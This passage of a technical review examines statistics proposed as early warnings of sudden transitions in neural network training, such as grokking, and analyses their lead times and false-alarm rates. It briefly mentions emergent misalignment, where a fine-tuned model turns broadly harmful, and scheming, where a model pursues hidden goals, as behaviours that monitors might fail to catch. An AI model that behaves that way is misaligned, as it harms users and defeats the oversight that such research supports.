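Two other studies, including Xu's, use the variance of the weights for a different purpose. Xu saved the weights at regular intervals and measured the share of their total variation since the start of training that lay along a single direction. In modular arithmetic that share was 68 to 83%. It fell before grokking in modular arithmetic and in a task on nested parentheses, but on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, it fell only after the network had generalized. Because the variation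 includes the whole distance the weights have moved since the first step, most of it may be drift rather than fluctuation around a stable state.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) uses a short sliding window of ten successive weight updates. At each position, it computes ten singular values, which measure how strongly the updates point in shared directions, and finds the gap where the ratio between neighbouring values is largest. According to its theory, learning along the strongest directions becomes unreliable when this gap closes, and a new ability can appear when a gap opens.

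The study followed two language models, with 72 windows for one and 41 for the other. The largest ratio averaged 2.17 and 1.73, respectively, and peaked at 5.90 and 2.86. In the runs with weight decay, all 24 grokking events occurred at the position of the largest ratio. An advantage of these ratios over a plain variance is that they stay the same if every update doubles in size.

However, the ratio that correlated most closely with the validation loss, at 0.87 in one pretraining run, came one position after the largest ratio in the list. A researcher can identify that position only after seeing the validation loss, and a close correlation does not by itself give any lead time.

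The theory in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* also gives the time a disturbed gap takes to recover, in a simplified case:

$$\tau_g \approx \frac{1}{\eta(h+\omega)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h$ is the average curvature of the loss along the two directions on either side of the gap, and $\omega$ is the weight decay. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\omega=0.5$, the recovery time is 2,000 steps even when $h$ is zero. Weight decay therefore limits slowing in flat directions, and the recovery time becomes infinite only if $h$ falls to $-\omega$. A researcher who measures only the curvature of the loss would wrongly expect the critical point at $h=0$.

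### A covariance matrix of example losses

Hennick and Corlouer developed the most complete loss-based warning. They track the losses of many individual examples, because a new ability should affect a group of examples together. When the optimizer starts to move along a direction that affects the whole group, the examples' losses should rise and fall together. This could happen before the network has moved far enough for the ability to work, and so before the average loss drops.

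To apply the method, a researcher first chooses $n$ probe examples and records the loss $\ell_i$ of each one at regular intervals. The last $W$ recordings form a window. Within it, the covariance between examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$K_{ij}=\frac1W\sum_{t=1}^{W}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big)$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ is the average loss of example $i$ over the window. Hennick and Corlouer call this $n\times n$ matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after an object from quantum chemistry. Its cost is low, since the losses come from running the network on the probes without computing gradients.

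Each eigenvalue $\mu_k$ of the matrix is the variance of one pattern of joint fluctuation, and the matching eigenvector gives the weight of each example in that pattern. If $\bar\mu$ is the average eigenvalue, the spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

The participation ratio estimates how many patterns account for the fluctuations:

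$$P=\frac{\left(\sum_k\mu_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\mu_k^2}$$

Four probe examples are enough to show how these behave:

| Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.69 | 2.58 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 2.94 |
| 16, 4, 4, 4 | 27 | 2.58 |

When the eigenvalues are equal, the losses fluctuate in four unrelated patterns of the same strength. If one eigenvalue grows to 4, the heat capacity rises and the participation ratio falls. If a second pattern then becomes strong too, both quantities rise.

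Hennick and Corlouer use the heat capacity as the warning and the participation ratio to describe the change. They infer that one direction dominates at the start and others join later if the heat capacity rises first, and that several directions are softening together if the participation ratio does. The eigenvectors identify the examples involved, which could help a researcher work out what the network is learning.

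The two statistics are less independent than they look, because the definitions imply that

$$P=\frac{n}{1+C/\bar\mu^2}$$

For a given average eigenvalue, the heat capacity determines the participation ratio, so the two measures can provide different information only when the total fluctuation changes.

Another version needs no time window. The researcher adds small random changes to the weights of one checkpoint and records how the probe losses vary together. This works from the first few steps of training. To leading order, though, the result depends only on the gradients of the individual losses and the size of the changes the researcher chose. It does not depend on the curvature, so this version cannot detect a weakening restoring rate.

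### When a softening valley raises the heat capacity

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives an early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. The proofs use majorization, which compares how unequal two lists of numbers are, and the breakdown of linear approximations. They don't claim the same guarantee for the participation ratio, which can change before or after the heat capacity.

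The quadratic model of one weight direction shows the conditions under which the warning should appear. Let $x$ be the displacement along a softening direction, and let $g_i$ be the slope of example $i$'s loss in that direction. A small displacement changes this loss by about $g_i x$, so a displacement with variance $V$ produces an eigenvalue of

$$\mu = V\sum_i g_i^2$$

At the bottom of the valley the slopes average to zero over the training set, but most individual slopes are not zero. The individual losses therefore depend on $x$ itself, while the average loss depends on $x^2$. This is an advantage because the average loss in the quadratic model hardly changes as a valley flattens. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient noise of $s=1$ and 100 probes with slopes of $+1$ or $-1$, reducing the curvature from 1 to 0.1 raises the eigenvalue from 5.3 to 50 and its contribution to the heat capacity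 about 90-fold.

The difficulty is that the slopes of the training examples also cause the gradient noise. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the average squared slope must be too. For probes taken from the training data, the same tenfold drop in curvature then leaves $V$ almost unchanged and reduces the eigenvalue from 5.3 to 0.5. The eigenvalue's contribution to the heat capacity falls by a factor of about 110, even though the valley is pulling the weights back less strongly. With held-out probes whose slopes stay the same, the contribution would barely change.

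The warning works as intended only if the disturbances stay equally strong while the valley flattens. This is least likely in a network that has already fitted its training data, as in grokking. In the grokking runs without batch noise, the variation within the window would mostly be drift.

Hennick gives two descriptions of second-order transitions in networks that are hard to reconcile. In one, which is the classical case, the loss valley flattens and the parameters become less constrained along certain directions. In the other, the parameters wander over a broad flat region until some movement becomes self-reinforcing, and the curvature then rises and holds the change in place. If the transitions in real networks follow the second pattern, then by the classical argument fluctuations should weaken as the curvature rises.

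### Four known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task becomes harmful much more broadly. In each setting, they reproduced a known transition and compared its timing with that of the rise in heat capacity. According to Hennick, the method detected the transitions early in all four settings and needed essentially no tuning. Hennick and Corlouer did not report a false-alarm rate.

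Deep linear networks are a problem for the theory because the theorem covers second-order transitions, and Hennick describes theirs as first-order. In this account, the network has to find a narrow valley that takes up a small part of weight space, and then it moves quickly along it. Hennick reports directly observing the losses fluctuate together while the network is turning in the new direction, before its predictions improve. These fluctuations may well be a usable warning, but critical slowing down would not be the reason for them.

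*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) works out the underlying dynamics exactly for networks with two layers, small initial weights and inputs rescaled so that every direction has the same variance. The target has several features, each with a strength $\sigma$. The network first turns its weights towards the directions of these features while the loss stays almost at its starting value. The size of each feature then grows as

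$$z(t)\approx \rho\,e^{2\sigma t}$$

where $\rho$ is the small initial size of the network's output. The feature becomes visible in the loss at about $t=\ln(1/\rho)/(2\sigma)$. With $\rho=10^{-6}$, that is 6.9 time units for a feature of strength 1 and 13.8 for one of strength 0.5. Between these times the network sits near a saddle, with some features learned and the rest still close to zero.

The classical statistics should give no warning near a saddle, but the heat capacity could still rise. The drift of the probe losses within a window is proportional to $z$ if the window is short compared with the growth time. This drift produces an eigenvalue proportional to $z^2$ and a heat capacity proportional to $z^4$. Halfway through the wait for the stronger feature, $z$ has grown a thousandfold and the heat capacity by a factor of $10^{12}$.

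How early the rise could give a warning depends on the background noise. In a simulation without noise, the rise is visible almost from the beginning. But $z$ is still only 0.001 at the halfway point, so ordinary batch noise could hide the rise until much later. Success in a noiseless linear network is therefore weak evidence about the lead time in a large model.

Larger networks may also lack a single event to warn of. In simulations from *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, the loss of a small network falls in steps, one for each feature. In the limit of very large networks, the steps merge and the loss declines smoothly as ever weaker features cross the threshold, although each feature is still either learned or not. The paper calls the loss alone "a poor clock" for this process. Its results do not carry over directly to deeper networks. With three layers and $\rho=10^{-6}$,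 the wait scales as $\rho^{-1/2}$, or 1,000, rather than as the logarithm of $1/\rho$, about 14. In earlier numerical work on deeper networks with one output, alignment still came before growth, but their time scales were no longer clearly separate.

### Other causes of a rise

The heat capacity depends strongly on the overall size of the fluctuations. If every fluctuation doubles, each eigenvalue grows fourfold and the heat capacity grows 16-fold, even though the pattern of fluctuations is unchanged. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 become 16, 4, 4, 4. In the quadratic model, cutting the batch to a quarter of its size has this effect. Dividing the heat capacity by the square of the average eigenvalue would remove this dependence, but the result, $C/\bar\mu^2$, equals $n/P-1$ and so contains the same information as the participation ratio.

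A shared trend is probably a more common cause, since a falling loss increases the variance in any window. Suppose 100 probe losses each fall by 0.1 over a window of 1,000 steps and also fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trend alone produces one eigenvalue about 200 times as large as the others. The participation ratio drops from about 91 to about 2, and the heat capacity rises more than 4,000-fold. An ability that the network learns gradually would have the same effect, even without an abrupt change.

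The obvious corrections have costs. Researchers could replace each loss by its change since the previous step, which removes a steady trend. But in the quadratic model the variance of the step-to-step change in $x$ is

$$2V(1-\rho)=\frac{2\eta^2s^2}{2-\eta h}$$

where $\rho$ is again the lag-1 autocorrelation. This tends to $\eta^2s^2$ as the curvature $h$ falls to zero, so the correction would remove the signal of a flattening valley along with the trend. Subtracting a fitted line is gentler but leaves any bend in the curve, and computing the covariance across copies of the network means training the copies.

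*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) warns that a one-off event, such as a severe drought, can raise the variance more readily than the autocorrelation, and therefore recommends checking that the two show similar trends. In training, one bad batch could have a similar effect. If it raised all 100 probe losses by 0.5 for a single step, the heat capacity in the example without a trend would be nearly 400 times higher for as long as that step stayed in the window.

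The heat capacity cannot serve as a separate check on the autocorrelation, because it does not depend on the order of the measurements. Shuffling the steps within a window leaves the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues unchanged. A second matrix that compares each loss with the other losses one step later would restore the missing information. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* likewise recommends that future methods use the full dynamics of a system and not only summary statistics such as variance and autocorrelation.

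Slower fluctuations can still affect the heat capacity indirectly. A window of limited length gives unequal eigenvalues even when the probe losses are independent and all have a variance of 1. The heat capacity is then about

$$C\approx\frac nW\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

provided that the window is much longer than the fluctuations. With 100 probes and 1,000 steps, it is 0.1 for losses with no autocorrelation and 0.95 for losses with $\rho=0.9$. The rise occurs because neighbouring measurements resemble each other and the window holds fewer independent ones. It could help to detect critical slowing down in cases where the variance stays flat. Unfortunately, a cut in the learning rate also raises the autocorrelation and would have the same effect.

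### The choice of probe examples

A change in the network shows up in the covariance matrix only if it affects the probe losses. Suppose that each of $n$ probes has independent fluctuations of variance 1, and that $m$ of them also share a fluctuation of variance 1 because a new ability is forming. The shared part adds $m^2(n-1)/n^2$ to the heat capacity. With a window of 1,000 independent steps, the results are:

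| Probes | Probes affected by the ability | Heat capacity from the ability | Background from the limited window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.025 | 1.0 |

If few probes involve the ability, adding more random probes makes the signal harder to find. The largest eigenvalue is more sensitive in this example. With five affected probes it is about 6, while the background alone would give a maximum of about 1.7 for 100 probes and 4 for 1,000. So a researcher would do better to look at the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors than to rely on the heat capacity alone.

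Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge that the choice of probes matters. Hennick replies that any interpretable method of detecting transitions has the same limit, since nobody can tell that a model's behaviour has changed without observing the behaviour. For the simple tasks in most studies, a fairly small random sample of the data captures most of the variation. Hennick does not expect this to hold for larger models and thinks researchers will have to decide what they want to observe and choose probes that respond to it.

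Hennick draws a comparison with quantum chemistry, where researchers must describe a molecule with a limited set of mathematical functions. If they choose the wrong set, they can miss the breaking of a chemical bond entirely. Chemists have methods for dealing with this, and Hennick hopes that similar methods are possible for networks.

The reply is fair, but accepting it means giving up part of the reason for wanting a generic statistic, which was to detect abilities that nobody had thought to look for. In work on emergent misalignment, researchers scored fine-tuned models every two training steps and tracked hallucination and malicious behaviour separately, because the two might emerge at different times. A probe set built around one could miss the other. For a trait such as scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals, it is even harder to know whether a few examples cover the forms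 it might take.

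## Warnings from gradients and curvature

Gradients and curvature take more computation to monitor than the loss, but they give more direct information about the loss landscape near the network's current weights. In small transformers, they often change long before test accuracy rises. The longest lead times come from an experiment that takes the same two training steps in both orders and compares the results.

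### Two batches in opposite orders

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, starts from a saved network and draws two random batches, A and B. One copy of the network takes a gradient step on A and then one on B. A second copy takes the steps in the reverse order. If the loss were a tilted plane, both copies would end at the same point. On a curved surface, the first step changes the gradient that the second step uses, so the copies end apart. The commutator defect is the distance between them divided by the lengths of the two steps:

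$$D = \frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches at the starting point. After the step on A, the gradient on B has changed by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where $H_B$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch B. Adding up both steps for each order gives

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

The distance therefore depends on curvature. Four gradient computations are enough to measure it, whereas the Hessian for Xu's network of 290,000 weights would have 84 billion entries.

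The distance is proportional to a curvature times one gradient, but it is divided by both step lengths and so by the product of two gradients. $D$ therefore behaves like curvature divided by gradient size. For example, a single weight with a curvature of 1 on both batches and gradients of 1 and 0.5 has a defect of 1. If both gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the defect rises to 10. Gradients shrink as a network fits its training examples, so the defect could rise then without any increase in curvature. With cross-entropy loss, which Xu uses, the curvature usually shrinks too and offsets some of this rise. Logging the gradient sizes alongside the defect would separate the two effects.

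### Lead times on three tasks

Xu first trained transformers on six operations modulo 97. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, four of the operations grokked and two never did. The warning criterion is a median defect above both 20 and ten times its early baseline. All 12 grokking runs, three for each of the four operations, met this criterion 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

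Xu then repeated the test on SCAN, the command benchmark, and on Dyck, in which the network must count the open parentheses at each position. The SCAN transformer had 1.5 million weights and 2,048 training examples, and the Dyck transformer had 150,000 weights and 50 training examples. Across a range of learning rates, the alarm preceded grokking in all 11 SCAN runs and all 15 Dyck runs that could be scored. Another SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm. In the slowest run on each task, the lead time was 96 to 97% of the run.

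Misses seem to have been more common in modular arithmetic at other learning rates. The same four operations grokked at all six rates Xu tried, but only 43 of the 72 runs (three seeds for each operation and rate) had an onset that Xu could use to analyze lead times. At the highest learning rates, the defect peaked at only 20 to 60, barely above the minimum for an alarm.

The lead times also depend on the definition of grokking. For three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the average lead is 4,700 steps if grokking means at least 98% test accuracy at three checks in a row, but 800 steps if it means reaching 95% for the first time. In a Dyck run at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm. It then crossed that level repeatedly and met the stricter definition only at step 11,900, so Xu lists a lead of 11,000 steps.

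### A forecast, or the end of memorization

An alarm that goes off 3% of the way through a run may have little to do with how the run ends. Grokking follows memorization by definition, so an alarm that went off when training accuracy reached 99% would also precede every grokking event, and by a very long time in slow runs. The defect is useful as a warning only if it does better than this trivial alarm.

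The alarm times contain little information about when grokking will happen. The table shows three groups of runs, each with a single learning rate and different random seeds:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| | 200 | 4,400 |
| | 200 | 7,500 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
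| | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs whose alarms came at the same step grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the last group, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last.

Xu fits the lead times of SCAN runs with the power law $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which a run groks, and reports an $R^2$ of 0.99. Xu takes an exponent above 1 to mean that the warning period grows faster than the grokking time, but an alarm that always went off at the same step $t_0$ would also give a slope above 1. Its lead would be $t-t_0$, which has a slope of $t/(t-t_0)$ on a log-log plot. With $t_0=1{,}500$, the slope is 1.6 for a run that groks at step 4,000 and 1.1 for one that groks at step 16,000. The close fit is also unsurprising, because the lead makes up most of the grokking time that Xu plots it against.

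The law breaks down within the range of the data. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which puts the alarm before the start of training. The same is true of any SCAN run that groks after about step 39,000. The Dyck fit, $0.239\,t^{1.132}$, also fails this way, giving a lead of about 71,000 steps for a run that grokked at step 68,000. The law also can't reliably predict the grokking step from an alarm. On the SCAN curve, an alarm at step 2,000 matches grokking at about step 8,000 and at about step 24,000.

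The defect also rises in runs that never generalize. It reached 30 to 50 times its baseline on the two operations that do not grok, compared with 500 to 2,000 times on the four that do. But the curves overlap early in training, so a researcher can separate the groups only afterwards. The defect also grew similarly on the four grokking operations when Xu trained them without weight decay and they failed to generalize. Xu concludes that the defect shows the landscape reorganizing and does not predict whether a network will grok.

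The SCAN and Dyck study reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, and its evidence is that none of them grokked. But a false-alarm rate depends on how many of those runs set off the alarm.

In one setting, the defect seems to mark something later than memorization. In a run of modular addition at a learning rate of 0.001, the defect rose sharply at about step 2,000 and test accuracy rose at about step 3,100, while Xu treats memorization as complete by step 500. The rise in the defect would give about 1,000 steps of warning to a researcher who already knew that the run was going to grok.

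### Raising and suppressing the defect

Xu also tried to change when grokking happens. In modular arithmetic, the weights move mostly along a few directions, which Xu identified from a previous run. Xu then weakened the part of the gradient outside 16 of these directions. Removing that part completely prevented grokking in all 12 runs, but so did restricting the gradient to 16 random directions, because a network with 290,000 weights can learn very little in so few directions. Removing only three quarters of that part is a better test. This delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps.

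Increasing the defect had no effect on when models grokked modular addition. Xu repeatedly pushed the weights along the direction in which the two endpoints differed, or along random directions, and all 27 runs grokked at around the usual step.

The results on the other tasks were mixed. A single push made the model grok Dyck earlier, at about step 1,500 instead of 2,900, but on SCAN it prevented grokking within the allotted steps. With repeated small noise, the model grokked SCAN at about step 8,500. Xu describes this as 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but the unmodified runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so it was about 11% faster than the fastest. Suppressing part of the gradient delayed grokking on Dyck to about step 4,500, but ordinary runs at that learning rate took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, so the delay could be chance.

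These interventions also change more than the defect. Pushes and noise move the weights to a different point, and a restricted gradient limits where the weights can go. The experiments are therefore better evidence that grokking requires movement in certain directions than that a high defect causes grokking.

### Rising curvature and falling curvature

Classical early-warning statistics respond to curvature that falls towards zero, whereas a rising commutator defect suggests that curvature is growing. Growing curvature slows recovery only near the highest curvature at which training is stable. So even if the commutator defect were a perfectly reliable warning, it would not be evidence of critical slowing down in the classical sense.

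The results of Xu's learning-rate sweep may reflect sharpness rising to the stability limit of $2/\eta$. The peak defect was about 10,000 at the lowest learning rate and 20 to 60 at the highest, a ratio of roughly 170 to 500. The two learning rates differ by a factor of 333, so sharpness that rose to the limit would produce a similar ratio. This explanation is uncertain because the defect does not directly measure sharpness and Adam changes the limit. If it is right, the rise in the defect is partly a side effect of ordinary training.

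### The spectrum of recent weight updates

Other proposed warnings use the singular values of recent weight updates. In the modular arithmetic study, Xu used windows of ten updates, taken from weights saved every 100 steps, and tracked the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values. By the time of grokking, this gap had fallen from its early peak in all 12 grokking runs with weight decay, by a factor of 40 on average. It fell in only one of 12 runs without weight decay, and that run eventually grokked too, at step 41,700. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, also by Xu, the gap fell in all 24 runs with weight decay and in one of 24 without.

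This separation looks better than it is, because the controls differ from the grokking runs in weight decay. Weight decay changes every update directly, so a statistic that only detected weight decay would get nearly the same score. The two operations that never grok even with weight decay would have been a harder control. The size of the updates also matters, since shrinking them all by a factor of 6.3 reduces the gap between the squares 40-fold even if their directions stay the same.

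*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) tested a related alarm on two-layer networks that learned addition modulo 71. The alarm goes off when the ratio between the squares of the second and third singular values starts to climb steeply. With windows of 20 updates, it went off in all 15 grokking runs and in none of the 15 runs without weight decay. But it went off a median of 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it confirmed grokking rather than predicting it.

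The result also depended on the activation function and the window length. These networks squared the input to each hidden neuron. When Xu switched to ReLU, a common alternative that sets negative inputs to zero, the networks still grokked but the alarm went off in none of the 15 runs. With windows of five updates, the alarm went off in all three control runs.

A second statistic in the same study measures how unevenly the hidden layer's responses to different training examples resemble one another. In the main experiment, it crossed its threshold in all 15 grokking runs, 84 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%, and in none of the 15 controls. When Xu varied the modulus and the share of the table used for training, it crossed the threshold in all 60 runs, at about epoch 11 to 25, including those that never grokked. The original controls, which were all runs without weight decay, had not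 revealed that the statistic could give false alarms in runs that never grok.

### Entropy and rank inside the network

The activity of a network's hidden layers can also change before its answers improve. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, recorded the last hidden layer of one-layer transformers on 512 training examples. They computed the covariance matrix of this activity, and its eigenvalues show how much the activity varies along each direction. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th eigenvalue in the total and $d$ is the width of the layer, the normalized spectral entropy is

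$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log d}$$

It is 1 when the activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. In these networks, with $d=128$, it fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which is equivalent to a drop from about 44 equally active directions to about 19.

In all 10 runs of modular addition, the entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps at some point before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. On a task with permutations of five elements, this rule gave warning in only five of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues also say that the entropy falls below 0.609 before every grokking event in modular arithmetic. This appears to conflict with their figures, because 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking and individual values went up to 0.654.

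They also forecast the number of steps left, $\Delta T$, from how far the entropy is above this value:

$$\Delta T \approx 245{,}000\,(\tilde H-0.609)^{1.65}$$

The reported error of about 4% is for forecasts made one step before grokking, when guessing that grokking will happen on the next step would be almost perfect. At the start of training, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average wait of 14,360, so an early forecast mostly repeats the average of other runs. The recommended interval for an individual run is 6,000 steps on either side of the forecast.

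Truong and colleagues describe the formula as consistent with critical slowing down, but it implies that the entropy falls faster as training proceeds. Solving for $\tilde H$ shows that the entropy falls about 2.5 times as fast with 1,000 steps left as with 10,000. Critical slowing down also concerns recovery from disturbances, while the formula describes only the smooth decline of one quantity.

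Two experiments tested whether the fall in entropy matters. In the first, Truong and colleagues mixed 10% of another example's activity into each example's, which kept the entropy high. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average ($p=0.044$, with 10 runs in each group). In the second, they trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell to 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.609, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps, so an alarm set at that threshold would have been false.

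A closely related measure can change mostly after grokking. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, the table of vectors that represent the input numbers. Effective rank estimates how many directions the vectors use. It kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after the network had generalized. The timing depends partly on the architecture. Adding layer normalization, which rescales activity inside the network, cut the share of the fall completed by the grokking step from 87% to 25%, so a small change to a transformer can move most of the signal from before grokking to after it.

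### Hessian eigenvalues and the gradient noise scale

Researchers can find the most extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian without writing out the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by it until one direction dominates. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) tracked the lowest eigenvalue this way at regular checkpoints. Averaged over seeds, it reached about −63 at a weight decay of 1 and −17 at a weight decay of 0.1. When a network learned two tasks at once, the task with the more negative curvature early in training tended to grok first, and its eigenvalue had moved back towards zero by the time it did.

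The control runs, which had no weight decay, also developed negative curvature but never grokked, so an alarm based on this eigenvalue would be false in those runs. The depth of the curvature doesn't explain the length of the wait either. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, the distance from a saddle with a curvature of −63 would grow by a factor of e in only about 16 steps, although Adam's rescaling could change that a great deal.

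*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect negative curvature before generalization. In its analysis, a network cannot learn the hard features of its data in the first stage of training and overfits slightly. Later, if there is enough data, negative directions appear in the Hessian and drive the learning of those features. This is closer to the classical picture of critical slowing down than a rising defect is, because a stable direction may become unstable. If the curvature along that direction passes through zero, displacements along it should recover slowly just beforehand. To detect this slowing, a researcher would have to know which direction to watch.

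The largest Hessian eigenvalue seems to be a weak indicator of generalization. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it correlated only weakly with the gap between training and test performance in small classifiers of handwritten digits. A measure that used the whole Hessian spectrum had the strongest correlation. These correlations are across different networks, so they do not show whether either measure changes before an event within one training run.

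The gradient noise scale needs only gradients. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of individual examples and $G$ is the gradient on all the data, it is

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\|G\|^2}$$

The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which the noise in a batch's gradient is as large as the gradient itself. It rises when the gradients of different examples start to cancel, which happens whenever training settles down. If the total variance of the per-example gradients stays at 1 and the full gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the noise scale rises from 1 to 100. Because it rises whenever training settles down, it would have the same weakness as the commutator defect as a warning of grokking. The total variance is more useful on its own, because it shows whether the noise has become stronger or weaker.

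### A detector scored on held-out runs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, chose an alarm rule and then counted its errors on runs with new random seeds. They trained small transformers on modular addition and recorded 19 quantiles of the log-probabilities that each network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. Within each window of training, they fitted a linear model that predicts the quantiles from their recent values. The relative error of this fit, called the residual, is large when the outputs change in a way that a linear model cannot describe.

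The test set had five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Ranked by the residual, a grokking run came out above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time. An alarm needs a threshold, and the results are then much weaker:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
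| 20 times the baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule was chosen in advance. With so few runs, the 95% interval for its median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, since training stopped at 6,000 steps and a few of those networks might have grokked later. On another set of four seeds, the middle rule detected none of the grokking runs and gave no false alarms.

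In a different set of 22 runs, the total size of the weights ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one 98% of the time. The largest residual in each run did so 41% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But weight decay differed between the runs and directly affects the size of the weights, so the 98% score may reflect the training settings more than an approaching event. When Wang and colleagues used one set of seeds to set both alarms to a 50% false-alarm rate, the weight-size alarm never went off in the test runs, while the residual alarm detected 75% of the grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps.

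One experiment comes close to measuring a restoring rate by multiplying the weights by small random factors at different points in training and measuring how far the network has deviated a short time later. With 1% noise, the average deviation was 0.090 in windows with a high residual and 0.029 in windows with a low one. Either a weaker pull back to equilibrium or faster growth away from a saddle would produce this difference. The comparison uses four runs in one group and five in the other.

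Wang and colleagues say that the residual is not a universal predictor of grokking, and they recommend it only for finding stretches of training that deserve a closer look. They also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm went off. Over 10 runs, this gave no reliable speedup compared with halving at fixed or random times, and one run failed.

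## Tests that count false alarms

Wang and colleagues discovered their detector's false alarms because they also tested it on runs that never grokked. Most studies of sudden changes in training could not have revealed false alarms, because researchers collect only runs in which the change happened and then look for an earlier rise in the warning statistic.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this kind of study to a mistake that lawyers make in court. In the Californian case People v. Collins, a prosecutor argued that a randomly chosen couple had a one in 12 million chance of matching the witnesses' description of two robbers. But the jury needed to know the probability that a matching couple was innocent, which can be far higher because a large city may contain several matching couples.

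Studying only systems that collapsed lets a researcher estimate how often variance rises before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often rising variance leads to one, which also depends on the systems that did not collapse. Selecting collapsed systems also picks up some that collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system that was not approaching any bifurcation, kept 266 runs that collapsed anyway, and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these collapses too. They recommend studying replicates of the same system, including those that never collapse.

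*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that stock market variability rose before every known crash, so a study of crashes alone would have made rising variability look like a perfect warning sign. But it also examined less famous periods of rising prices and found seven strong rises in variability that were not followed by a crash.

Results for ecological records are worse. The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) cites a survey in which rising variance gave a correct warning in 16 of 170 cases, or 9%. False alarms made up 53% of cases and missed shifts 38%, so about 15% of the alarms were correct. More data would not always help. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs without having a critical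 transition.

Some grokking forecasts have the same weakness. Truong and colleagues fitted their entropy formula to 1,428 measurements, all from 10 runs that grokked, and the formula would also predict a grokking time for a run that was never going to grok. Xu fitted the power law for SCAN lead times to the 11 of 13 runs that set off the alarm and later grokked.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that an alarm goes off before 90% of events and in 10% of quiet runs, and that 5% of runs have an event. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 have an event and 45 of these set off the alarm. The other 950 runs produce 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or 32%. In general, if $s$ is the share of events detected, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the share of runs with an event, then

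$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

The base rate, $b$, is the share of runs with an event. When the same alarm goes off, it is correct 90% of the time if the base rate is 50%, but only 8% of the time if the base rate is 1%.

Experimenters usually choose settings in which the event is common, so a larger share of their alarms is correct than would be in ordinary use. In Wang and colleagues' test set, five of the 17 runs grokked, and four of the 10 alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs grokked and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

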